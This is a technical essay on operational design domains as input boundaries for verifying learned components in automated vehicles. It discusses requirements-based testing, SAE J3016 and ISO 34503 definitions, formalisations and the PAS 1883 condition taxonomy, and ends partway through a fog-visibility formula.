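# Operational design domains as the input boundary for verifying learned components

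## Why requirements-based testing needs a bounded input space

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, traffic and time of day. The term is used mainly for road vehicles. For example, a manufacturer might claim that a car can drive itself on motorways in daylight with no more than light rain, and make no claim about other conditions.

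Such claims are acquiring legal weight. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected them to enter into force in January 2027. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the draft rules require manufacturers to define the ODD and present a safety case, an organised argument that they have validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope.

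The usual way of testing safety-critical software depends on knowing which inputs the software can receive. Self-driving cars contain neural networks, and nobody can list all the inputs to a network fed by a camera. Safety engineers also propose using the ODD in place of such a list. It is easiest to see how much the ODD has to replace by looking at a program whose inputs can be listed.

### Testing against requirements

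In requirements-based testing, every test checks a requirement written beforehand. The requirement is that for every input $x$ in a set $A$, the output $f(x)$ has a property $P$. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) uses the template "*if* precondition, *then* the component *shall* postcondition", where the precondition defines $A$ and the postcondition is $P$. For critical systems such as aircraft and medical devices, developers must be able to trace each test to the requirement it supports.

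Since $A$ is usually too large to test in full, testers divide it into classes whose members they expect to behave alike, and test a few members of each. For example, a speed limiter might have one input, the car's speed $v$ in whole km/h, stored as a 16-bit integer. According to its data sheet, the speed sensor outputs values from 0 to 250. The limiter should block acceleration when $v$ is above 120.

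| Speed $v$ | The limiter shall | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | report a sensor fault | −50, −1 |
| 0 to 120 | allow acceleration | 0, 60, 120 |
| 121 to 250 | block acceleration | 121, 180, 250 |
| above 250 | report a sensor fault | 251, 300 |

That makes ten tests for 65,536 possible values. Testers choose many of their values near the boundaries to catch errors such as a programmer typing "120 or more" where the requirement has "more than 120", which makes the test at 120 fail. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, also uses valid classes and boundary values for normal-range tests, and classes of invalid values for robustness tests.

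What entitles anyone to go from ten values to 65,536? Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report on the DO-178C wording, works through the answer. The guidance defines an equivalence class, roughly, by the condition that testing one member is as good as testing any other. To get such classes, Cantone looks for a relation between inputs that is

- reflexive (every input is related to itself),
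- symmetric (if $a$ is related to $b$, then $b$ is related to $a$), and
- transitive (if $a$ is related to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is related to $c$).

Any relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive divides the input set into classes that cover it without overlapping. Cantone proposes treating two inputs as equivalent when they drive the program along the same code path. This works well for the limiter because the program has a handful of branches that an engineer can read, and every speed from 0 to 120 takes the same one.

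The report also gives an example of a relation that does not divide a set into classes. If two numbers are related when they differ by at most 2, then 3 is related to 5, and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. Closeness therefore cannot be used to define classes, which matters in practice when the inputs are images.

The limiter's input range, 0 to 250, marks where normal operation ends and robustness testing starts. It also becomes a one-line check in the code that reports a fault if $v$ is below 0 or above 250. Years later, in a customer's car, that check can detect an input outside what the normal-range tests covered. In ordinary software, defining the test boundary and adding the runtime check takes almost no effort.

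Each additional input multiplies the number of classes to test. In *Requirements-based Test Generation for Functional Testing*, Wong (2012) splits one input into three intervals (below 3, 3 to 7, above 7) and a second into another three, which gives nine classes. With $n$ inputs and three intervals each, there are $3^n$ classes.

### The same method with a camera

A learned component is a part of a system, typically a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Suppose it receives one colour image of 640 by 480 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600 integers from 0 to 255. The component's input space, the set of everything it can receive, then has $256^{921{,}600}$ members, a number with about 2.2 million digits. Splitting the range of every value into three intervals, as in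 Wong's example, would still leave $3^{921{,}600}$ classes, a number with about 440,000 digits.

A bigger problem than the number of possible images is that nearly all of those images are meaningless. If the 921,600 values are chosen at random, the result is coloured static, which no working camera on a road will ever produce. Setting a range for each value, which worked well for the limiter, excludes none of this static, because its values lie between 0 and 255 just as a photograph's do. Testers need the set of images that a camera on a car could actually produce, and no requirement lists them.

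Cantone's code-path relation doesn't help either, because a standard feed-forward network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image. All $256^{921{,}600}$ images therefore fall into a single class, so one test would be enough, which is absurd. Grouping images by similarity fails because similarity is not transitive, as the numbers 3, 5 and 7 illustrate. Changing one pixel value at a time can turn a picture of an empty road into one with a child on it, with no visible difference at any single step.

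Mozumder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a requirement derived from a Virginia traffic law against following too closely: if there is a vehicle within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the learned component shall not accelerate. The postcondition is easy to check, since the commanded acceleration must be at most zero. The precondition is hard to specify because it has to pick out a set of images of 900 by 256 pixels. "In the same lane" would have to cover solid, dashed and double lines, worn paint, curves, every type and colour of vehicle, and every kind of light. They conclude that no existing method for specifying machine-learning behaviour can describe such features across the range in which they occur.

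One way to test a requirement is to learn its precondition from images. Testers label training images with terms such as "in the same lane", tune an image generator on them, and use it to produce new test images that fit the description. On 23 requirements over four datasets, this produced realistic tests that exposed faults. The method is useful for finding errors but weaker as a definition of the input set, because what counts as "in the same lane" now depends on a second learned model, whose own errors somebody has to check.

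Carmakers met this difficulty years earlier with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Under the standard, testers derive test cases from requirements and equivalence classes, as the limiter's testers did. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that the standard also assumes engineers have fully specified what each component does, and gives as a counterexample the question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" At the workshops behind *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), practitioners wanted to know what the standard's requirement for complete test coverage could mean for a deep network. Verifiable low-level requirements emerged as one of the greatest challenges.

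The 2017 analysis proposes specifying the data instead of the function, and using coverage in place of completeness. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) develops this into a requirement that the data cover the input domain sufficiently, with riskier inputs better represented. That is sensible, but coverage is a fraction of the input domain, so somebody still has to define that domain.

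The need for a boundary also appears in the mathematics. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a trained model as a function $f: X \to Y$ from an input space to an output space, and supposes a true function $g$ that gives the right answer for each input. The model is correct if $f(x) = g(x)$ for all $x$ in $X$. Since $g$ is usually unknown and $f$ is rarely perfect, Pai replaces "for all" with a probability of failure:

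$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model's output for input $x$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in use. In Pai's worked example, a network detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety assessment allows the component containing the network at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per flight.

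Whether a network stays within a budget like that depends on $X$ and $\Pr_X$ as much as on the network. Suppose a hypothetical network errs on one clear image in a million and on one foggy image in a hundred. If 0.1% of images are foggy, the failure probability is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ per image. If 10% are foggy, it is about $10^{-3}$, roughly ninety times higher for the same network, so a failure rate means very little without the conditions behind it.

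### The operational design domain as a repair

The proposal is to define the input boundary by conditions in the world instead of by pixel values. "No fog" clearly describes the weather, but it is practically impossible to express as a constraint on the 921,600 numbers that make up an image.

In cars, the operational design domain (ODD) applies to the automated driving system (ADS) as a whole, which may contain several learned components. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task while engaged. That task includes steering, accelerating, slowing down and signalling, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), based on the roles the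 design gives to the human and the system. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, as Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains, while at Levels 3 to 5 an ADS does the driving when engaged.

The term ODD is used differently in aviation and road driving. In aviation, Pai uses it for a description of $X$, the model's input space. In road driving, an ODD describes the vehicle's surroundings. The model's input depends on those surroundings, but also on the lens, the sensor and any processing applied to the image before it reaches the network.

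Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems, sets out what developers must demonstrate once they have defined the conditions. The vehicle has to operate safely within them. It also has to detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. An ODD therefore has two jobs:

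- to delimit what developers must test, and
- to show at run time when the test evidence no longer applies.

These are the two uses that the limiter's engineers got from "0 to 250".

Developers use the ODD to choose test environments, set up simulations and judge whether their datasets cover enough. Hawkins distinguishes two reasons for limiting the ODD. One is perception, such as cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle. The other is the vehicle's driving performance, such as longer stopping distances on water or ice. If developers cannot show sufficient safety within the ODD they first chose, they may have to narrow it. A manufacturer that cannot demonstrate safe driving in snow can exclude snow, a freedom developers do not have when defining a pedestrian.

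The UN work also covers the second job. A proposed revision to the guidance on the new rules, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" when describing operation outside the ODD. The new wording fits the typical case better, because a car can leave its ODD by entering a tunnel or a rainstorm without anyone breaking a rule.

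The same definition of an operational design domain may not suit both testing and run-time checks, because they may demand different degrees of precision. Testing happens before release, so testers have time to look up what the nearest weather station recorded, watch the video again and argue over whether a drizzle counted as light rain. At run time the vehicle has its own sensors, perhaps a map and a data link, and very little time. A limit of 2.5 mm of rain per hour works well for sorting recorded drives, but a car whose only rain sensor is there to switch on the wipers may be unable to check it.

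An ODD element can also be easy to check on the road but too coarse to limit testing. "Daylight", for example, can be checked with a clock and a position, but it covers both noon and the quarter of an hour when the sun shines straight into the lens. A team could collect thousands of hours of daylight driving with hardly any glare in them. Adding detail everywhere would not solve the problem, because Hawkins warns that very detailed ODDs can become large and intractable. He suggests starting with a coarse description and refining an element to find out whether the extra detail makes a difference to the vehicle. Experience in operation can also show where detail matters, for instance when a sensor turns out to be sensitive to particular lighting.

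If an ODD omits an important condition, Hawkins notes, developers may never consider it in their safety work, and unanticipated hazards can follow. The run-time check also fails, because a vehicle cannot compare its surroundings with a limit that nobody wrote down. The limiter's fault check catches a speed of 251 even if nobody had imagined that value, but an ODD has no equivalent check for a condition it does not name.

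## What SAE J3016 means by an operational design domain

Most later definitions of an ODD start from the one in J3016. The 2021 edition defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". It gives a non-exhaustive list of examples ("including, but not limited to"): restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

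A feature is a single function, such as automated driving in motorway traffic jams. One car may have several features, each with a single ODD of its own. SAE's examples include a cruise control for motorways in fair weather, and a driverless lorry that collects parts at a seaport by day and takes them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. An ODD can contain many conditions, and all of them have to hold at once. If an ODD requires a motorway, daylight and no more than light rain, a dry motorway at night is outside it.

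### How the wording developed

In the first edition of J3016 (January 2014), SAE used the term "driving mode" instead of ODD. It now advises against that term because it is imprecise and leaves out many of the conditions that make up an ODD. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation described an ODD as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", and gave road types, speed range and environmental conditions as examples. According to DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, SAE based its 2018 definition on that wording.

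A definition that mixes the old and new terms is still in use. ACT Research's *What is operational design domain*, a consultancy's web page, gives a definition that it attributes to J3016, with "driving modes" as the only example of an operating condition. The page doesn't name an edition, but the wording probably comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2016), which was published between the editions that used the old and new terms.

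SAE International's *J3016* has used the current wording of the definition since at least its 2018 edition. ASAM, an industry association that is developing a language for writing ODDs, quotes the 2018 definition in its *OpenODD Concept Paper*, and it matches the 2021 text word for word. A joint working group of SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) prepared the 2021 edition, which is technically equivalent to ISO's counterpart, ISO/SAE PAS 22736.

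SAE J3016 omits the word "properly" from the earlier American definition. It defines an ODD as the conditions in which the system is meant to function, without specifying how well it does so.

### An intention and an open list

The phrase "specifically designed to function" describes what the manufacturer intended. The manufacturer sets the ODD, just as it sets the feature's level of automation. SAE states that levels are assigned, not measured, because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would establish a feature's level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot drive. By the same reasoning, a car that drives badly in light rain still has light rain in its ODD if the manufacturer designed it for those conditions.

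An ODD can also be narrower than the range of conditions the system could handle. SAE notes that its limits may reflect expected revenue or the manufacturer's approach to risk. The manufacturer makes no claim about what happens outside the ODD, but leaving it is not in itself evidence of danger, since a robotaxi may be able to drive in a suburb that its ODD excludes.

Nobody can tell from J3016 alone when an ODD is complete, because its definition introduces the conditions with "including, but not limited to". SAE deliberately gives less detail on operating conditions than on the roles of driver and system, because the range of possible ODDs is so wide. Later documents list conditions, but J3016 has no equivalent of the limiter's data sheet, which specified the input boundary with two numbers.

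The ODD boundary is also imprecise about how long a condition can go unmet. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines are obscured for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a map or following the vehicle in front. When they later disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. SAE explains that such transient changes are not necessarily an ODD exit, because the automated system determines when a change calls for a handover or a stop. The example doesn't say how many seconds of missing lane lines are too many, which a tester would need to know to sort recorded drives into "inside" and "outside".

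### Where it was designed to work, where it works and where it may be used

People use "the ODD" for three different sets of conditions:

- $D$, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for,
- $S$, the conditions in which the system works safely, and
- $U$, the conditions in which somebody may use it.

J3016 defines an ODD as $D$, the conditions under which a system is designed to function. Other documents use the term for both $D$ and $S$, the conditions under which the system is safe, sometimes within a few pages. PAS 1883, the British specification *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), adopts the SAE definition in its list of terms, but its introduction describes an ODD as the environment in which a system can drive safely. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023), also contains both definitions.

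A French decree of June 2021 distinguishes the domain for which engineers designed a system from its field of use, $U$, which consists of particular routes or areas and must comply with the design domain. DGITM argues that weight limits and low-emission zones do not belong in an ODD, since they apply to a vehicle regardless of how well it drives itself.

Confusing $D$ with $S$ does the most damage, because a safety case is supposed to connect them. Its claim is

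$$D \subseteq S$$

or in words, that the system works safely wherever its manufacturer designed it to work. Failures in $D$ are evidence against the claim. If "ODD" means $S$, the claim becomes $S \subseteq S$, which is true of every system, including one that crashes daily.

If an ODD meant the conditions in which a car works safely, any car could be given a perfect record by excluding the conditions in which it failed. Suppose a car designed for motorways in daylight makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 test hours in those conditions. If its ODD is the set of conditions it was designed for, the car has made one dangerous error per 100 hours inside its ODD. But nine of the errors happened in the ten hours when the sun was low, so somebody who reads the ODD as "where it works safely" can say that low sun was outside it, which leaves one error in 990 hours. That error happened behind a tanker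 with a mirrored tank, and excluding mirrored tanks as well would leave no errors.

Developers can still narrow an ODD after bad results, as Hawkins suggests. The manufacturer can add "sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon" to the ODD and test again. Anyone who knows the time and location of a drive can then decide whether it was inside the ODD without knowing how it ended. Errors on the new drives count against the car.

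DGITM also finds practical problems with the second reading. If an ODD is derived from what a system can do, its terms will differ between systems, which makes a common vocabulary hard to agree on. Taken literally, this reading would require the ODD to cover every hazard that the system can handle without unacceptable harm, so developers could not write the ODD until they had analysed all those scenarios in detail. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which DGITM quotes, is more workable because the boundaries are declared first and the system must then be free from unreasonable risk within them.

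### The design, the place and the present moment

J3016 has no term for conditions that nobody designed a system for. ISO fills the gap with three definitions that reuse most of SAE's wording and differ in how they begin. An operational domain (OD) is any set of operating conditions, real or synthetic. A target operational domain (TOD) is the set in which a system will be expected to operate. The current operational domain (COD) is the set that exists right now in the immediate vicinity of the vehicle. For a hypothetical shuttle bus, they might look like this:

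| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OD | any set of conditions | all weather and traffic on Swedish roads |
| ODD | what the manufacturer designed for | town roads up to 50 km/h, daylight, rain below 2.5 mm/h, no snow |
| TOD | what to expect at the deployment site | the road from station to hospital, 7 am to 7 pm, all year |
| COD | what surrounds the vehicle now | station road, 2.10 pm, dry, two cyclists ahead |

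ISO's account of how the ODD relates to the TOD is confusing. The relevant clause first states that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD. A few paragraphs later, it states that the ODD of any system operating in the TOD can generally be expected to be a superset of the TOD. It then allows for either, depending on the system's design and requirements.

Both statements make sense if "TOD" refers to two different things. One is a specification. A council that wants a shuttle might write down the hours, streets and weather in which it has to run, and any bidder's ODD must include all of that. ISO describes the TOD in this sense as a requirement on every system that is to operate there. The other is the site itself, with everything that happens on it, which in practice no ODD covers completely. If $T_{\text{written}}$ is the council's list and $T_{\text{actual}}$ is the street, then

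$$T_{\text{written}} \subseteq D \quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{actual}} \not\subseteq D$$

can both be true of the same shuttle in the same town.

Even then, "superset" is often too strong for the actual site. The shuttle's ODD includes town roads in many other places, and the hospital road has snow and dark winter evenings that the ODD excludes, so neither set contains the other. The safety concern is the part of the TOD outside the ODD. Testing inside the ODD provides no evidence about that part, and ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk there.

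Some of the confusion seems to be inherited from PAS 1883, which in 2020 had no separate term for a target domain. Khastgir gives the example of a city council that develops an "ODD definition" as part of a procurement specification, and at the time there was little else to call it. ISO kept the example three years later, although by its own definitions a council that has designed no vehicle is writing a TOD.

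### Shakeri's formalisation

In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) objects that SAE does not define "operating condition" or "restriction" and does not relate the ODD to any wider domain. Other researchers have had to invent terms such as "situation" and "facts" to make up for this, often without defining those either. Shakeri also considers "ODD taxonomy" a misnomer. A list that includes rainfall and road type describes the world and is the same for every car, while an ODD is specific to one system and changes when engineers change a sensor.

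The proposed repair starts from attributes, each with a set of permitted values. If attribute $A_i$ takes values in $V_i$, the operational domain is the set of all combinations:

$$\mathrm{OD} = V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_n$$

This is narrower than ISO's usage, in which any set of conditions can be an OD. In Shakeri's small example, road type is motorway, regional or rural, and a pedestrian is either present or absent, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. A specification is a list of statements about attributes, joined by "and", with "not" also allowed. The ODD contains the combinations that make the specification true:

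$$\mathrm{ODD} = \{\,c \in \mathrm{OD} \mid \mathrm{Spec}(c) = \text{true}\,\}$$

For "motorway and no pedestrian", one of the six combinations qualifies. The COD is the combination that holds at the vehicle's present time and place, and checking it means evaluating the specification:

$$\mathrm{COD} \in \mathrm{ODD} \iff \mathrm{Spec}(\mathrm{COD}) = \text{true}$$

This separates the ODD, which may be infinite, from the finite text that specifies it. It also removes the circularity from the mathematics, although Shakeri's verbal definition of an ODD still contains the word "safely". The equations depend only on attribute values, so an empty motorway still satisfies "motorway and no pedestrian" even if the vehicle crashes there.

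Writing the statements down also exposes small errors, including one in the paper. A third statement in the example limits the vehicle to a speed "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula is $A_3 < 60$, which excludes 60. Boundary tests for the speed limiter are meant to catch this kind of error.

The formalisation is less helpful for conditions that nobody mentions. Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption, under which a specification that does not mention an attribute allows every value of it. An ODD that does not mention road type therefore permits all road types. A stricter default is possible, but only for attributes that somebody has listed. If smoke is not among $A_1$ to $A_n$, a clear motorway and one covered in smoke are the same element of the OD, so no specification can admit one and exclude the other.

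Shakeri also acknowledges that measurement is unresolved. The COD in the equation consists of true values, but a vehicle has only sensor readings. Shakeri leaves statements about duration for later work, so the formalisation cannot yet express how long lane lines may be missing. ISO suggests treating duration as part of the attribute, with a boundary such as two minutes of heavy rain.

### Difficult cases

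Suppose a car's radar fails on a dry motorway at noon, with every ODD condition satisfied. SAE J3016 treats this as a system failure, not an ODD exit. Normal operation requires the vehicle to be within its ODD and free of such failures. A check of the ODD alone would therefore pass even though the car cannot reliably detect what is in front of it. The ODD definition also doesn't capture the drastic change in the input to a network that uses the radar.

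An annex to ISO 34503 uses a wider term, operational design conditions, for an ODD that also includes aspects inside the vehicle. China has suggested a similar division in UN drafting work. Its proposed footnote, recorded in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, would limit "ODD" to conditions outside the vehicle and allow a different term for all conditions. DGITM instead gives each degraded version of a system its own ODD. The car without radar then counts as a different system, perhaps one whose ODD has a lower speed range and excludes fog. This keeps the boundary meaningful after a failure, but developers have to collect test evidence for every degraded version they intend to use.

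An object that nobody listed, such as a mattress on a permitted motorway, is harder to classify as inside or outside the ODD. SAE's examples suggest different answers. In one, a driverless vehicle meets unannounced roadworks "within its ODD" and requests a new path from a remote human. In another, a traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene, cannot continue, and hands over to the human. SAE defines such a handover as a response to either a system failure or an ODD exit. Nothing in the car has malfunctioned, so the crash scene is apparently outside the ODD, although the example mentions only traffic jams on freeways. This reading comes very close to defining the ODD by whether the feature could handle the situation.

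DGITM leaves objects and other hazards out of the ODD. Including them would make a car highly automated for some hazards and only partly automated for others, and its driver would have to know which were which. Carmakers would also have to publish what their systems can detect, which is probably among their most closely guarded data. Some French organisations nevertheless prefer a scheme with a category for objects.

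DGITM's choice seems better for a safety claim, because the mattress is then inside the ODD and a collision with it counts against the car. But it makes testing harder, because the ODD then puts almost no limit on what may appear in test images, although it can still reduce the roads and weather they have to cover.

SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor and enforce their own ODD limits, and to prevent engagement outside them. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the feature on. Khastgir goes further in a note to PAS 1883, saying that drivers should not be able to activate a Level 1 or 2 feature when its ODD conditions are not met. Without such a lock, a driver may interpret "fair weather" differently from the engineers who chose the test drives. The ODD can still limit testing, but enforcing it at run time depends on a driver who may not have read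 the manual.

ISO calls the ODD of a Level 5 system unlimited, with operation possible everywhere. SAE requires only that the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive a conventional vehicle within its region of the world. White-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice may still stop it. A car confined to the United States for legal or business reasons can also count as Level 5, although SAE elsewhere accepts business reasons as a source of ODD limits.

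Even Level 5 has a boundary, but it is set by human driving ability rather than a list of operating conditions. A snowy road is inside the boundary if a typical driver could manage it, and a car has no sensor that can measure this.

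## The list of operating conditions in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 provide the list of operating conditions that SAE left open. Both use a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of attributes, each of which is a named operating condition such as rainfall or lane width. Manufacturers write an ODD by choosing attributes from the list and stating the values they designed the system for.

An ODD written this way is only as precise as its attributes. To sort recorded drives into "inside" and "outside", testers need a measure for each attribute that they can all apply consistently. Rainfall has a partly adequate measure, but other attributes on the list, such as mirages, have none.

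### From a British specification to an ISO standard

BSI, the UK's standards body, published the first edition of PAS 1883 on 31 August 2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, meets an immediate need in industry and does not have the status of a British Standard. PAS 1883's technical author was Khastgir, at the University of Warwick. Its steering group included the Met Office and the National Physical Laboratory, which may be why the clauses on weather are the most exact.

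When PAS 1883 launched, Zenzic reported in *BSI taxonomy to help fast track safe automated driving* that the document was already helping to shape an international standard. That standard, ISO 34503, was published in August 2023 as *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. According to ASAM, ISO 34503 uses the taxonomy from PAS 1883 and adds a high-level format for writing ODDs down.

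BSI then turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard, *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025). It published the guide on 13 March 2025 and withdrew Khastgir's 2020 edition on 25 March. Anyone citing "PAS 1883" needs to give the year, because the name now covers both a withdrawn specification and a current guide. FAME's *Weather* (2025), an entry added to an EU-funded glossary eleven weeks after the withdrawal, still refers readers to the 2020 edition.

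### The three branches

Both PAS 1883:2020 and ISO 34503 divide operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The table shows one path down each of these branches in the PAS 1883:2020 list.

| Branch | Next level down | One path further down |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, drivable area, junctions, special structures, fixed road structures, temporary road structures | junctions → roundabouts → mini → with traffic lights |
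| Environmental conditions | weather, particulates, illumination, connectivity | weather → rainfall → moderate rain |
| Dynamic elements | traffic, subject vehicle | traffic → agent type → animals |

Scenery is everything with a fixed location, including traffic lights, even though they change colour, and bridges that open for ships. This branch is very detailed in places. For example, Khastgir distinguishes five kinds of roundabout, each with or without traffic lights. A road surface can be loose, segmented (such as cobblestones) or uniform (such as asphalt). It may have cracks, potholes, ruts or swells, and it may be icy, flooded or wet. The list of road types contains an error, because Khastgir announces five main types but names seven.

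Environmental conditions include particulates and connectivity as well as weather. Particulates cover fog, sea spray, dust, smoke and volcanic ash. Connectivity covers mobile networks, satellite positioning and radio links to other vehicles, and it matters only for systems that need them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) treats the connection as only one part of the ODD, even for remotely driven vehicles. Khastgir notes that data quality and latency are essential for such systems, but sets no limit for either.

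Dynamic elements are the things that move. Traffic has attributes for density, volume, flow rate, type of road user and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Parked cars also count as traffic. The vehicle's own speed is another ODD attribute. Unlike rain, speed is under the vehicle's control, so a car can leave its ODD by accelerating and return by slowing down.

This branch is the shortest, although other road users cause much of the difficulty of driving, because ISO puts their behaviour into test scenarios instead of the ODD. An ODD can specify which road users may be present, such as pedestrians, but it hardly limits what they do. Whether a pedestrian steps out from behind a van is part of a scenario.

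### What a short ODD includes

Users decide for themselves how far down the list to go. A city might write "roundabouts", while a manufacturer might specify mini-roundabouts without traffic lights. Under Khastgir's rule, which ISO kept, naming a parent attribute admits all its children, including those the ODD does not mention. If attribute $A$ has children $A_1$ to $A_k$, then writing $A$ means

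$$A = A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_k$$

An ODD that allows "rainfall" without further detail allows cloudbursts, and one that allows "particulates" allows volcanic ash. This is a good rule for a safety case because a crash in a cloudburst then counts as a failure of the car, which gives the manufacturer a reason to specify the conditions precisely.

Manufacturers avoid this by adding detail. ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, and whose ODD should include that limit. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft that went to a vote, used "shall" in this example, which in a standard marks a requirement. The 2023 edition uses "should", although the general sentence before the example still requires more detail wherever a system needs it.

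ISO 34503 has a similar rule for places. If an ODD names a zone, it includes everything inside that zone unless explicitly excluded. For example, if a manufacturer lists a town centre without any exclusions, the ODD also includes the town centre's level crossings and cobbled market square.

The parent rule does not help with conditions missing from the list, so both documents let users add them. ISO 34503 requires users to place each new attribute correctly in the hierarchy, justify it and avoid conflicts with existing attributes.

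Extending the list can make an existing ODD ambiguous. The 2020 edition does not list hail under weather, and Khastgir mentions it only in a note, as something users may take into account. If a manufacturer's ODD allows "weather" and a regulator later adds hail to the list, it is unclear whether the ODD now includes hail. ISO limits the parent rule to "predefined" subattributes, which suggests that it does not, but the answer then depends on which version of the list the manufacturer used. Manufacturers could avoid the problem by naming the edition and any extensions in the ODD.

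Users may also leave out attributes that are irrelevant to their system. The definition format determines whether a missing attribute is allowed or forbidden.

ISO 34503 adds a requirement that whoever writes the ODD provide an objective measurement for every attribute. The attributes must also allow the system to determine whether it is still inside its ODD. The standard does not supply the measurements, so users have to work out for themselves how to measure attributes such as blurred lane markings. In ASAM's early description of the project, *ISO/AWI 34503*, the planned standard included basic test procedures for the attributes, but the published version explicitly excludes them, along with requirements for monitoring.

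### How precise the attributes are

The 2020 edition is precise about some attributes and offers only a name for others.

| Attribute | Definition in PAS 1883:2020 | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate 2.5 to 7.6, heavy 7.6 to 50, violent 50 to 100, cloudburst above 100 | physical unit |
| Wind | average speed and gust speed in m/s | physical unit |
| Day and night | day above 2000 lx, night below 1 lx | physical unit |
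| Snowfall | light if visibility is over 1 km, moderate from 0.5 to 1 km, heavy below 0.5 km | human sight |
| Fog | visibility in metres | human sight |
| Mirage, surface contamination | none | name only |

The rain bands, given in millimetres per hour, are as clear as the speed limiter's input range only if the time and area over which the rate is averaged are stated. Khastgir requires both. Suppose 0.5 mm of rain falls in one minute and the rest of the hour is dry. The rate is 0.5 × 60 = 30 mm/h averaged over that minute, which is heavy rain, but 0.5 mm/h averaged over the hour, which is light. If a car's ODD allows only light rain, the averaging interval determines whether the car was outside its ODD during that minute.

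Averaging over an area has the same effect. Weather radar gives one average value for each square on a map. If it rains at 8 mm/h over a quarter of a square and the rest is dry, the radar gives 2 mm/h. The square counts as light rain, while a car under the cloud is in heavy rain. Khastgir warns that the rate at the vehicle's position may be much higher than the reported figure, and that the mix of drop sizes can also matter. The bands are optional, and users may choose others.

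Wind needs both an average speed, with a recommended averaging interval of 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust speed, which is the highest value of a 3-second rolling average. Users may also sort wind by the Beaufort scale, on which a strong breeze starts at 10.8 m/s and a gale at 17.2 m/s. Those speeds apply 10 metres above open, flat ground, but a car drives much lower, often between buildings. Khastgir also advises developers to consider combinations, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, which no single threshold captures.

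Khastgir calls the range between the night and day thresholds, from 1 lx to 2000 lx, low ambient light. Street lamps usually put several lux on the road, so a lit street at midnight falls in this range and not under night. A very dark winter afternoon may also fall in it. An ODD limited to "day" therefore excludes some daytime driving, and one that allows day and night but not low ambient light would exclude most lit streets at night.

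Illuminance does not capture glare from a low sun either. The taxonomy describes that with separate attributes for the sun's elevation in degrees and its position relative to the vehicle (in front, behind or to one side). Elevation is easy to check after a drive, but relative position is harder because it changes at every bend.

The suggested classes for cloud cover overlap slightly. Meteorologists measure cloud cover in oktas, or eighths of the sky, and a sky with one okta of cloud falls under both "clear" (0 to 1 okta) and "partly cloudy" (1 to 2 oktas).

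#### Conditions defined by what people can see

Snowfall is graded by how far an observer can see, not in millimetres, and only where snow alone limits the view. Khastgir explains that snowfall rates are hard to measure and that the effect on a vehicle may depend more on how quickly snow builds up on surfaces. To distinguish light snow from moderate snow, the observer needs a clear line of sight of a kilometre, which is rare in a town.

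For fog, Khastgir suggests the meteorological optical range, which an instrument can measure. It is the distance over which air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. If the beam weakens at a constant rate $\beta$ per metre, the range $V$ follows from

$$e^{-\beta V} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

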